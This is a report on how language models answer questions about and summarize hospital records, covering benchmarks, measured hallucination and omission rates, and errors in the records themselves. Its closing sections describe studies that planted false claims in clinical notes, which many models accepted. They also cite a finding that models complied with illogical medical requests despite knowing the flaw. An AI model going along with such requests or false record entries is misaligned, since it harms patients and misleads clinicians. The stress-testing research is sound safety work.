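The similarity scores average several automatic measures of shared wording, meaning and medical terms. They are useful for ranking systems, but a score of 36.3 does not mean that 36.3% of the answers were right, because a correct answer in different words loses points. F1 is easier to interpret. It combines precision, the share of selected sentences that were correct, with recall, the share of correct sentences that the system selected:

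F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When finding evidence, the winning system selected 67.6% of the sentences that experts had marked as essential (its recall). Of all the sentences it selected, 60.2% were essential (its precision), and experts had marked nearly half of the rest as useful background. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63.7.

Majeedi and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A program tried different instructions and worked examples on 20 practice cases and kept the ones that scored best. The model then judged each note five times, and the system kept the sentences selected in at least three runs.

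Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) won the task of interpreting the question. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a clinical administrative assistant and showed it three worked examples. Adding examples raised the average score on the practice cases from about 19 to 29.

Jonker and colleagues won the linking part with a majority vote among three models, but one of those models scored 81.2 alone and without examples. In answer writing, they had GPT-4.1 choose the best of several models' drafts and came third, less than a point behind WisPerMed. This method scored 35.6, while a single model scored 35.5. They conclude that such small gains don't justify the extra cost and delay in a live hospital system.

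Models can make mistakes even with a short excerpt. In one case, the model concentrated on diagnostic terms and overlooked sentences about treatment. In another, it correctly identified a patient's cirrhosis but added two complications that the note did not support.

Models did better at linking answers to their sources than at finding the evidence, perhaps because it is easier to trace a finished answer back than to decide in advance what is relevant. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used this idea to find evidence by having their model draft answers first and then pick the sentences those drafts depended on. This method placed third with a score of 62.9.

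The best linking system had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 75.9%, so the links it gave were usually right, but it missed about a quarter of the correct links. A clinician could use such links to check an answer quickly, but a missing link would not mean that a statement was unsupported. Most of the models in these entries date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Complete records in Finland

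In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues tested models on complete records, without retrieval. They wrote 1,664 questions and answers about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. They ran 14 freely available models on their own computers, so no data left the institution.

Llama-3.1-70B did best, with 95.3% of its answers correct. Qwen3-30B, less than half its size, reached 95.1%. A simple text-matching program got 45.4%, which means many of the questions required some interpretation. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish had no consistent advantage over general ones.

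The weakest results involved timelines and quantities. One question asked whether the patient had received cancer treatment before surgery, which requires finding both events and comparing their dates. The models averaged 62.8% on it, with individual scores from 4.7% to 98.7%. Another asked for the percentage of progesterone receptor expression, a figure in the pathology report, and scores ranged from 25.0% to 95.7%. At least one model did well on each question, so current models can answer both. But no single model was best on every question, and a high average doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on the question a hospital's doctors care about most.

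Record length made only a small difference to the best models. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 96.3% to 94.7%. These groups contained different patients and questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The score of Llama-Poro-2-70B, a Finnish-language model, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records did not fit in its context window.

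The longest of these records had 26,739 tokens, far fewer than most ChatEHR queries at Stanford. The Finnish study therefore supports having a model read the whole record when it is a focused set of cancer notes, but it can't show how well this works on a history several times as long.

The researchers reviewed the best model's answers and found clinically significant errors in 2.9%. They also asked every question in two wordings with the same meaning. In just under 1% of responses, one wording produced the correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. A doctor who asked only once would not know that the answer depended on the wording.

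### Tracking what is present, absent or past

Another approach is to sort out negation, family history and dates before the language model receives anything. Stinard's system, EpiKG, does this with a graph, a network that connects the patient to conditions, medicines and hospital stays. MediGRAF, the prototype by Thio and colleagues, also stores the record as a graph but does not label findings as present or absent.

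EpiKG first finds each mention of a condition or medicine in the notes and labels it as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history or historical. It chooses the label using 122 patterns of wording, such as "denies" and "ruled out". Each link in the graph keeps its label, the dates when the fact was true, and the date when someone recorded it.

When a question arrives, EpiKG sorts it by type and searches the graph accordingly. A question about the patient's current state retrieves only current facts, and a question about the past retrieves earlier ones. For a question about change, the software compares the facts from two hospital stays, here called A and B:

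- added = in B but not in A
- removed = in A but not in B
- continued = in both

In Stinard's example, the record lists lisinopril and metoprolol for the first stay, and atorvastatin and metoprolol for the second. The software therefore reports that doctors added atorvastatin, stopped lisinopril and continued metoprolol.

*ClinicalBench* tests this design with 400 questions about the 43 patients, most of whom had two hospital stays. Stinard gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, different material from the record and scored its answers with a program that looks for keywords.

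| Material given to the model | Keyword score |
|---|---|
| No patient record | 21.8% |
| Passages retrieved by shared words | 52.0% |
| Passages retrieved by similar meaning | 50.8% |
| Graph and passages, without labels | 50.0% |
| Graph with labels, same search for every question | 46.2% |
| Graph with labels, software guesses the question type | 60.2% |
| Graph with labels, software is told the question type | 68.5% |
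| All notes | 59.2% |

Labels raised the overall score only when the search also suited the question. On their own, they raised the score on questions about negated findings from 66% to 89% but lowered it on questions about the order of events from 55% to 10%, because the model tended to list the labels instead of working out the sequence.

Stinard, an emergency physician, then rated answers to 120 of the questions without knowing which version had produced them. Stinard judged 76.7% of the graph system's answers safe and 2.5% potentially harmful, compared with 60.8% and 5.8% for the same model with no patient record. The model without the record could still rate fairly high on safety because saying that information is missing is usually safe. Only 30.8% of its answers were helpful, compared with 67.5% of the graph system's.

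The person who gave these ratings designed both the system and the test, and founded a company that is exploring products based on the system. Two outside physicians also rated answers to 50 of the questions. They agreed that the graph system's answer was fully correct for 46% of these questions, and the baseline's for 24%. But their individual ratings differed: the more senior physician's showed a gap of 30 percentage points between the systems, and the resident's showed a gap of only two.

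The physicians' ratings suggest that a model does better with a patient's record than without one. They give no evidence that a graph is the best way to supply the record, because the physicians did not rate any answers based on all the notes or on ordinary retrieval.

The systems did worst on questions about change over time. Stinard rated only 16.1% of the answers safe across both versions, and none of the graph system's 15 answers was fully correct. Every reference answer for these questions mixed up medicines given only during a hospital stay, such as intravenous antibiotics, with those the patient took home. The graph system may well have made the same mistake, since any error in the two lists it compares would carry over into its answer.

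### Why automatic scores can mislead

The keyword scorer gave the same 15 answers a score of 100%. It checked for words such as "added" and "discontinued" but not whether the comparison was right. Similarly, on questions about a patient's current state, it could mark an answer that a condition was "not found in current records" as correct even when the patient had the condition, because the answer contained the word "current".

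The scorer agreed with Stinard on 54.2% of 240 answers. It was too strict on 97 and too lenient on 13. Most of the overly strict marks came from bad reference answers. Software had drafted these answers, and Stinard found that 56% of those reviewed were wrong or needed correction. The software had often taken "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure was over, so the scorer marked down models that read the phrase correctly.

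Using a language model as the judge raised agreement with Stinard only a little, from 46.7% with the keyword scorer to 56.7%, on 30 answers from a pilot. It also cut the graph system's lead over the model with no record from 47 percentage points to 28.5, although the answers were the same.

The scorer's bias also affects comparisons between systems, because the graph system tends to repeat the question's terms in its answers. A hospital reading a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore ask who or what scored the answers, and whether clinicians checked the reference answers.

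### Questions that build on each other

Clinicians sometimes ask follow-up questions. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, tested 24 models on conversations about 967 patients from MIMIC-IV, each with one to five discharge summaries. A conversation might include a question about the symptoms that brought the patient to the hospital, then one about what the doctors found, then one about whether any of those symptoms led to the next stay.

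The test contains 8,036 questions about patients' care, or about eight per conversation. After each one, the model must identify the note and section that support its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions with five answer choices each, and 12 medical experts reviewed and corrected them all. Where possible, the wrong choices in later questions build on those in earlier ones, so a model that makes an early mistake will later be offered wrong choices consistent with it.

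Kim and colleagues report that models were worse at identifying the source than at answering the question. In tools that show citations, a correct answer with the wrong source wastes the time of a clinician who tries to check it. Kim and colleagues also found that errors compounded over a conversation, and that models that scored well on single questions did not reliably do well on linked ones.

Even if each answer is independent of the others, a model that is right 95% of the time would get eight in a row right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Most ChatEHR sessions consist of a single question, so this problem affects a minority of them. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect guide to live use, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

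### Whole-record reading compared with retrieval

*ClinicalBench* is the most direct comparison of the two methods on real notes. The model scored 59.2% with all the notes, compared with 50.8% and 52.0% with the two kinds of ordinary retrieval. The difference was greatest for the order of events, where the model scored 82.5% with all the notes and 45.0% with passages retrieved by similar meaning. This is plausible because a few separate passages may leave out one of the events or the dates that connect them.

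Graph-based retrieval appears to do better still, but much of its lead comes from the two question types on which the scorer is least reliable. On questions about the patient's current state, the graph system scored 70% when told the question type, compared with 18% for all the notes. On questions about change, it scored 97%, compared with 57%. Without these two types, Stinard's figures give 65.6% for the graph system and 65.9% for all the notes. When the graph system had to guess the question type, as it would in a hospital, it scored 62.2%.

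Akinrele and colleagues instead found that retrieval worked slightly better, but they tested much smaller models. The performance of stronger models probably drops less when the input includes a lot of irrelevant text. On this evidence, a hospital with a capable model should give it the whole record when the record fits in the context window, because ordinary retrieval works less well.

Many of the records that clinicians most need help with will not fit in a model's context window. The software then has to select or divide the material, and none of these studies shows how much accuracy this loses on a real history of several hundred thousand tokens. Graph-based retrieval may be most useful for these records, because it can keep dates and negations attached to each fact when most of the surrounding text is missing. Researchers would need to test it on much longer records, with clinicians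 scoring the answers.

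## Invented, wrong and missing details in summaries used in hospitals

Clinicians ask ChatEHR for summaries more often than for anything else, in about 30% of their queries. A summary can go wrong in more ways than the answer to a single question, because the model chooses which facts to include as well as how to state them. The table shows the errors that researchers usually count, with hypothetical examples for the woman with the leg clot. Her record lists an epidural catheter and a latest creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, and it doesn't mention a stroke.

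| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The record has nothing to back the statement | "She had a stroke in 2019." |
| Inaccuracy | The record contradicts the statement | "Her latest creatinine is 1.2." |
| Omission | A relevant fact in the record is missing from the summary | No mention of the epidural catheter |

Hallucinations and inaccuracies are both claims the record doesn't support. A checker can find them by comparing the summary with the record, but finding omissions takes a different kind of check.

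### Checking a summary claim by claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model splits the summary into short statements of one fact each, or atomic claims. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way.
2. For each claim, the software retrieves the facts from the record that resemble it most, along with the date and type of each note. The best versions retrieved 50 facts.
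3. The model compares the claim with those facts and gives a verdict. "Supported" means that the record backs the claim, "not supported" that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" that the record does not mention it.
4. The software counts the verdicts and works out the share of each.

One of their examples is a summary about a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. It yielded 30 claims, of which VeriFact found 27 supported. It rejected a claim that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts mentioned other heart problems but not that one. It also rejected a claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed that they had done so for a procedure. The last claim, that he had arrived with vomiting, had no match in the retrieved facts. The unsupported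 rate was therefore:

(2 not supported + 1 not addressed) / 30 claims = 10%

To test the system, 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements from summaries that physicians or the model had written about 100 intensive care patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need almost two and a half hours to check a summary with 60 claims, which is why hospitals want software to do it.

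On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of atomic claims, and on 92.7% of statements when it used whole sentences instead. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the atomic claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude from this that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison favors the software, because a clinician would normally agree more often with a consensus than with another clinician.

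Most claims in the AI-written summaries were also correct, so a checker could score well by approving nearly everything. When at least one clinician judged an atomic claim in an AI-written summary to be "not supported", agreement among the clinicians fell to 34.0%. Some of that drop results from how this group was defined, since one clinician's doubt was enough to include a claim. Still, the low agreement leaves researchers without a firm standard for testing the software on the claims that matter most.

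VeriFact also makes errors. Its accuracy was still rising at 50 retrieved facts, so it probably rejects some true claims because it fails to retrieve the supporting entry. The model also sometimes splits sentences badly. For example, one sentence listed several tests and several negative findings, and the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. It chose "not supported" more often than clinicians did, and "not addressed" less often. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true and cannot detect omissions.

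### ChatEHR's summaries

Shah and colleagues adapted this method to monitor ChatEHR. They split both the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters instead of single claims. For each piece of the summary, the system retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether they directly support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies. The team ran the check on a month of summaries from the pilot and on a 10% sample of sessions after the general launch.

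| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The rates hardly changed when ChatEHR reached a much larger group of users. However, the number of unsupported claims varied widely between summaries. Half of the later summaries had at most one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. If the sample is typical, ChatEHR produced about 7,100 summaries in those 12 weeks, containing more than 16,000 unsupported claims, or roughly 200 a day.

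When people reviewed the pilot summaries by hand, they found that most errors were of four types:

- the wrong order of events
- confused numbers, such as laboratory results or vital signs
- the wrong person credited with an action
- a mistaken idea of the overall plan, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

Timelines and quantities were also among the hardest questions for the models in the Finnish study, and the woman's enoxaparin treatment depends on both.

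It is less clear how many of the 2.33 unsupported claims could hurt anyone. The second prompt includes an instruction to rate each summary's potential harm from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but Shah and colleagues give no results for these ratings. The check also counts a fact as unsupported if inferring it from the record requires outside medical knowledge, so some flagged statements may be conclusions that a doctor would accept.

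Shah and colleagues do not report testing the adapted checker against clinicians, so its error rate is unknown. The combined total of hallucinations and inaccuracies is probably more reliable than the split between them, because VeriFact had difficulty with a very similar distinction.

### Epic's summaries at UC San Diego

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied physicians' comments on 147 summaries produced by an Epic tool. In August and September 2024, before the tool's release at UC San Diego Health, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians there tried it on recent patients' records in a test environment. Two specialists in clinical informatics then sorted their comments by subject.

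| Subject of comment | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant summary | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as too little room for notes | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucinated or wrong information | 5 |

The tool was limited to 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined, and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. It used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models can take in many times more text, so omissions from this cause should now be much less common.

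But the tool also left out facts from notes it had received. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note in the tool's input. A larger context window would not necessarily prevent that kind of omission. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's single fixed prompt was part of the problem, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart.

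The most worrying of the five comments on wrong information concerned a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The narrowing was listed as severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Severity helps determine whether a patient needs a new valve, so a doctor who trusted the summary could have undertreated the patient. This was an inaccuracy by Stanford's definitions, but the San Diego reviewers grouped inaccuracies with hallucinations.

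In these counts, physicians who used the tool on real records reported missing facts more often than wrong ones. The counts are not error rates, because the physicians commented on what they happened to notice and did not compare every claim with the chart. A simple rating would have hidden some of these problems, because physicians' written comments included criticism of some summaries they had marked as positive on Epic's own form.

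### Epic's inpatient summaries in seven hospitals

Epic also has a tool that summarizes the records of hospitalized patients, Inpatient Insights. According to AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026), Inova Health System introduced it to help clinicians cope with data scattered across notes and laboratory results. In a medRxiv preprint of August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated the tool across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their main figures, which cover 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

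Bodanki and colleagues built a detector that splits each summary into atomic content units. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) describes these units as verifiable facts, so they are similar to VeriFact's atomic claims. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five others, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

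The evidence is too weak to support Yesil Science's conclusion that the AI fabricated nearly one in eight of its clinical facts. Physicians checked the hallucination detector on only 295 claims, and it agreed with them on 96.95%, or all but nine. But if about 12% of claims are hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians about 88% of the time.

Nine disagreements are also a lot when the detector, at its usual rate, would flag only about 35 of 295 claims. If it was wrong equally often on the other summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8.7%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 14.8%, if every mistake was a missed hallucination. The uncertainty is larger than this range because the five summaries may not have been typical.

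The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, so this does not mean that 94% of the information was missing. But a fact that appears in only one note is much more likely to be left out. In the woman's case, that could be the cardiologist's reason for prescribing clopidogrel.

The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both versions can be accurate, but one is incomplete if it leaves out an important fact that the other includes. A nurse and a doctor who read different versions could therefore start with different ideas of the same patient. Only 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification, and these results support the others' caution.

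### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The seven-hospital figures can be converted into errors per summary, the measure used at Stanford:

40,452 claims / 671 summaries ≈ 60 claims per summary

60 × 11.79% ≈ 7 flagged claims per summary

The evaluations of ChatEHR and Epic's tool differed in almost every respect, so ChatEHR's lower figure of 2.33 is not reliable evidence that Epic's tool makes three times as many errors.

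| Place | Measure | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Hallucinations and inaccuracies per summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500-character pieces | 2.33 |
| UC San Diego | Comments by subject | Ten physicians | 46 on missing information and 5 on wrong or invented information, in 147 summaries |
| Seven-hospital system | Share of claims flagged as hallucinations | Automated detector, on single claims | 11.79% |

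Summary length alone could explain much of the gap. A ChatEHR user can ask for a few lines on one problem, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake than a full account of a hospital stay. Shah and colleagues do not report how many claims ChatEHR's summaries contained, so readers cannot convert their figure into a percentage. The error count also depends on how the text is divided. When one piece of a summary contains several errors, a checker that explains its verdict in a sentence or two may miss some of them, while one that checks each claim separately can count them all.

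The same performance can look very good or very bad depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per summary. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) counted by sentence across 450 notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) counted by summary and found that, of 100 written by GPT-4, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant, and 33% had no errors.

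These results are closer than they look. If each of 60 statements independently had a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, the share of summaries with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)⁶⁰ ≈ 59%

A vendor could truthfully advertise such a tool as more than 98% free of hallucinations, although most of its summaries would contain one. A hospital choosing between two tools would need to run both on the same patients' records and have the same people or software check the results.

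### Physicians' own errors

None of the three evaluations shows how many errors a physician would have made in summarizing the same records. The best evidence on this comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 hospital stays of three to six days at UC San Francisco. Working in rotation, 22 physicians checked the treating physician's summary and GPT-4 Turbo's summary of each stay against the original notes, without knowing which summary was which.

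| Average per summary | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Physicians made nearly two errors per summary, so it would be unfair to expect none from a model. Their summaries contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of these hallucinations may have been true facts that a physician learned at the bedside but nobody recorded. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference in total errors between the physicians and the model.

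The reviewers rated the two sets about equally for quality and had no clear preference between them. They found the model's summaries more concise but less comprehensive. The potential for harm was low in both sets, but higher in the model's summaries.

Nigam Shah has remarked that nobody knows whether two unsupported claims per summary is good or bad, and these figures give at least a rough answer. If we exclude omissions, which the ChatEHR check doesn't count, the San Francisco physicians made 0.96 errors per summary (0.31 + 0.65) and the model made 1.16. ChatEHR's rate of 2.33 is higher than both, but it comes from a strict automated checker, and ChatEHR often has to summarize years of records rather than a few days in the hospital. A fair test would run Stanford's checker on physicians' summaries of the same patients.

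Other comparisons suggest that the gap between models and physicians is small. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. Physicians' summaries were slightly more complete and the model's slightly more concise. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

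In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI-written summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. One AI-written summary gave worsening blood sugar as the reason a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug. The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. The dose had gone up, so a quick look at the medicine list would have seemed to confirm the summary.

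More recent evidence is more favorable to AI. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that automated drafts reduced safety risks compared with the incomplete summaries that rushed physicians often write. All these comparisons assess the quality of drafts. A hospital can have a physician correct each draft before using it, as in the ten-week pilot that Stanford University (2026) describes. The final error rate then depends on how well the physician checks.

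### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a summary wrongly states that the woman with the leg clot has had a stroke, her doctor can search the chart for it or ask her. If a summary leaves out a lung nodule, as in Busch's example, nothing in the summary prompts the doctor to look for it. To be sure that a summary has no important gaps, a clinician has to read the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

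Claim-by-claim checking doesn't detect omissions. A summary that correctly gave the woman's age, weight, clot and creatinine but left out the catheter would pass, because every claim in it was supported. Like precision in a search, the score depends only on what the model included. A developer could improve the score by making summaries shorter, since they would have fewer claims to get wrong. A hospital that compared tools only by their unsupported claims might therefore choose the one that leaves out the most.

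Omissions are also harder to agree on than false statements, because whether a missing fact matters depends on the reader's purpose. In San Diego, one summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although doctors had changed her medicines because of it. The physician who noticed wondered whether the model was biased against symptoms that affect women. A single case can't show such a bias, but if a model consistently left out some conditions, each summary would still look complete.

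The San Diego physicians probably missed some omissions too. They were testing the tool and had access to the original notes, but nobody asked them to read each patient's entire chart. A doctor on a busy ward would probably notice fewer omissions than they did.

In the San Francisco comparison, reviewers judged that 11 errors could cause permanent harm or worse. The model made six of them and physicians made five. Ten of the 11 were omissions.

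*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a way to find omissions. Clinicians first list the key facts that each patient's summary must include, and a jury of language models then checks whether they are there. The paper compares the jury's verdicts with the majority vote of seven physicians using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The jury scored 0.81, and a single human expert scored 0.67.

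This works well for testing a tool before release, but writing a list for every patient on a ward would take too much of clinicians' time. The result also depends on who writes the list. An anesthesiologist would almost certainly include the woman's epidural catheter, while a kidney specialist might not.

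## When the record itself is wrong, old or incomplete

The checks described so far compare a model's answer with the patient's record, so they don't catch errors that the model repeats from the record.

The woman with the leg clot shows how much this can matter. Her creatinine is now 1.6 mg/dL, which calls for 52 mg of enoxaparin once a day. Suppose that another hospital measured that value and never sent it on, so the latest result in her record is 0.8 mg/dL from last year. Then:

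(140 − 78) × 52 / (72 × 0.8) × 0.85 = 3,224 / 57.6 × 0.85 ≈ 48 mL/min

A model using this value would recommend 52 mg every 12 hours, twice the correct daily dose, even though it would cite a real laboratory entry and correctly do the arithmetic and apply the label's threshold.

An outdated weight could do even more harm, because weight affects both the clearance and the dose.

| Values the model uses | Clearance | Dose | Daily total |
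|---|---|---|---|
| Current: creatinine 1.6, weight 52 kg | 24 mL/min | 52 mg once a day | 52 mg |
| Old creatinine of 0.8 | 48 mL/min | 52 mg every 12 hours | 104 mg |
| Old weight of 70 kg | 32 mL/min | 70 mg every 12 hours | 140 mg |

At her current weight, the recommended dose changes at a creatinine of about 1.27 mg/dL. Any outdated result below that level would lead to the same doubled dose.

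### How often records are wrong

Medicine lists often differ from what patients take. In *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026) studied 751 older Dutch patients on several medicines. Nurses visited the patients at home, without the practice's list, and asked what they took. The researchers compared the answers with the family doctor's and the pharmacist's records. The three lists differed for 72% of patients and 22% of medicines. The data are from 2010 to 2012, and better links between practices and pharmacies may have reduced these rates since.

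About a third of the mismatches were differences in dose. Roughly half were medicines missing from the family doctor's list, or about one prescribed medicine in nine. Painkillers had a higher mismatch rate than average, at 44%. Nine patients also took anti-inflammatory painkillers bought without a prescription, which a list of prescriptions would not include. These drugs make bleeding more likely in someone on enoxaparin. Hospital patients have similar problems. In *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies*, half of older patients in Jordan had at least one unintentional discrepancy.

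The missing medicines also give a rough idea of how much care from other providers a record can omit, since a specialist's prescription may never reach the family doctor. The overall rate of such gaps is hard to measure because an unreported visit leaves no entry to count.

Penicillin allergy entries are wrong even more often. The review *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* includes an Australian study of 622 patients with a reported penicillin allergy, of whom 91% tested negative. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions aimed at delabeling* cites a pooled analysis of 1,202 low-risk patients. Doctors could remove the allergy label for 96.5% of them, and nobody had a serious reaction to the test dose.

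These labels affect treatment. In *Rising to the Challenge*, an account of a program at a US veterans' hospital, 25 of the 53 patients who lost the label then received a penicillin-type drug, half of them within a day. But some labels are right. In *PEN-DEL*, a project with older inpatients, staff removed 24 labels and restored one after the patient developed an extensive rash. A model that repeats a penicillin allergy is therefore probably repeating an error, but ignoring the entry would be unsafe.

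Copied text makes old information look new. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the note's author had written only 18% of the text, while 46% came from earlier notes and 36% from templates. Copied text can be accurate, but if a doctor copies "creatinine 0.8" from last year's note into today's, the old result appears under today's date.

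Entries in the wrong patient's chart are the hardest to count, because staff can report only the mix-ups they notice. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned choosing or handling the wrong patient's record. One physician searched for a patient and clicked on the name, but was still in the previous patient's record. In another case, someone uploaded a surgical consent form to the wrong file. The reports show how these mistakes happen but don't give an error rate.

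Different parts of the same record also disagree. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 8,042 details in 105 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care records, with the same patients' structured data. The structured data did not support 27% of the details. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, 16% in physicians' notes and 17% in nurses' notes. Some of these details are true events that nobody entered in the structured data, so 27% is not an error rate for the notes. Still, the mismatch means that neither source can be treated as the truth on its own. An NHS team testing a model had the same problem, because coded data could not supply reliable answers to check it against.

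Patients find mistakes too when they read their notes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 136,815 US patients, of whom 29,656 replied. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these considered it serious. The very serious ones included wrong diagnoses, wrong medicines, the wrong side of the body and notes about somebody else. Patients who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* surveyed 210 patients, of whom 12.4% found errors.

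*Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyzed 1,655 comments that patients attached to their own records. About 36% concerned errors, gaps or disagreements. One patient wrote that the injured foot was the left, not the right. Some comments disputed what happened at a visit, so patients' reports need checking as well.

### Whether models notice planted errors

Researchers can measure how models handle a false record by planting the error themselves. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes the largest such experiment, a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 20 models. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and short invented cases.

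The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, including almost 47% of those in discharge notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models treated this as ordinary guidance. Girish Nadkarni, who co-led the study, and his colleagues concluded that models are more likely to accept a claim when it is written in confident clinical language.

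The basic prompt in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* asked the models to look for false information. A clinician who asks for a summary gives no such hint, so models might miss even more in ordinary use. On the other hand, hospitals generally use large models, which did better in the study. Models with more than 30 billion parameters mostly accepted less than 25% of the false information, while those with fewer than 10 billion accepted over 45% on average. Today's large models are also stronger than the ones tested.

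An earlier study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models would build on fabricated details in clinical cases. They did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. A warning in the system prompt is therefore worthwhile, but a large share of the errors remained.

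*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had enough knowledge to recognize the flaw, so a lack of knowledge does not explain all of these failures. Better training could correct this compliance.

Better training would help less with the old creatinine result. A model can recognize bad advice about cold milk from its general medical knowledge, but a creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL is normal, and many patients have a penicillin allergy. To flag such an entry as possibly wrong, a model needs a conflicting entry, a suspicious date or a new test. The planted-error experiments mostly measure whether models can spot implausible claims, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can catch more ordinary record errors.

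### How AI errors get back into the record

Models now write parts of the record as well as read it. A scribe tool drafts a note, a clinician signs it, and the software files it with the other notes. If the clinician misses an error, the next model reads it as part of an ordinary signed note. That model may repeat the error in a summary, which another clinician may then paste into a new note.

AI can introduce errors into the record when it drafts visit notes, as most US hospitals already use it to do. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) collected feedback from users who reported medication errors, inaccurate diagnoses and statements credited to the wrong person. Users noticed these errors, but any they missed are more likely to stay in the record.

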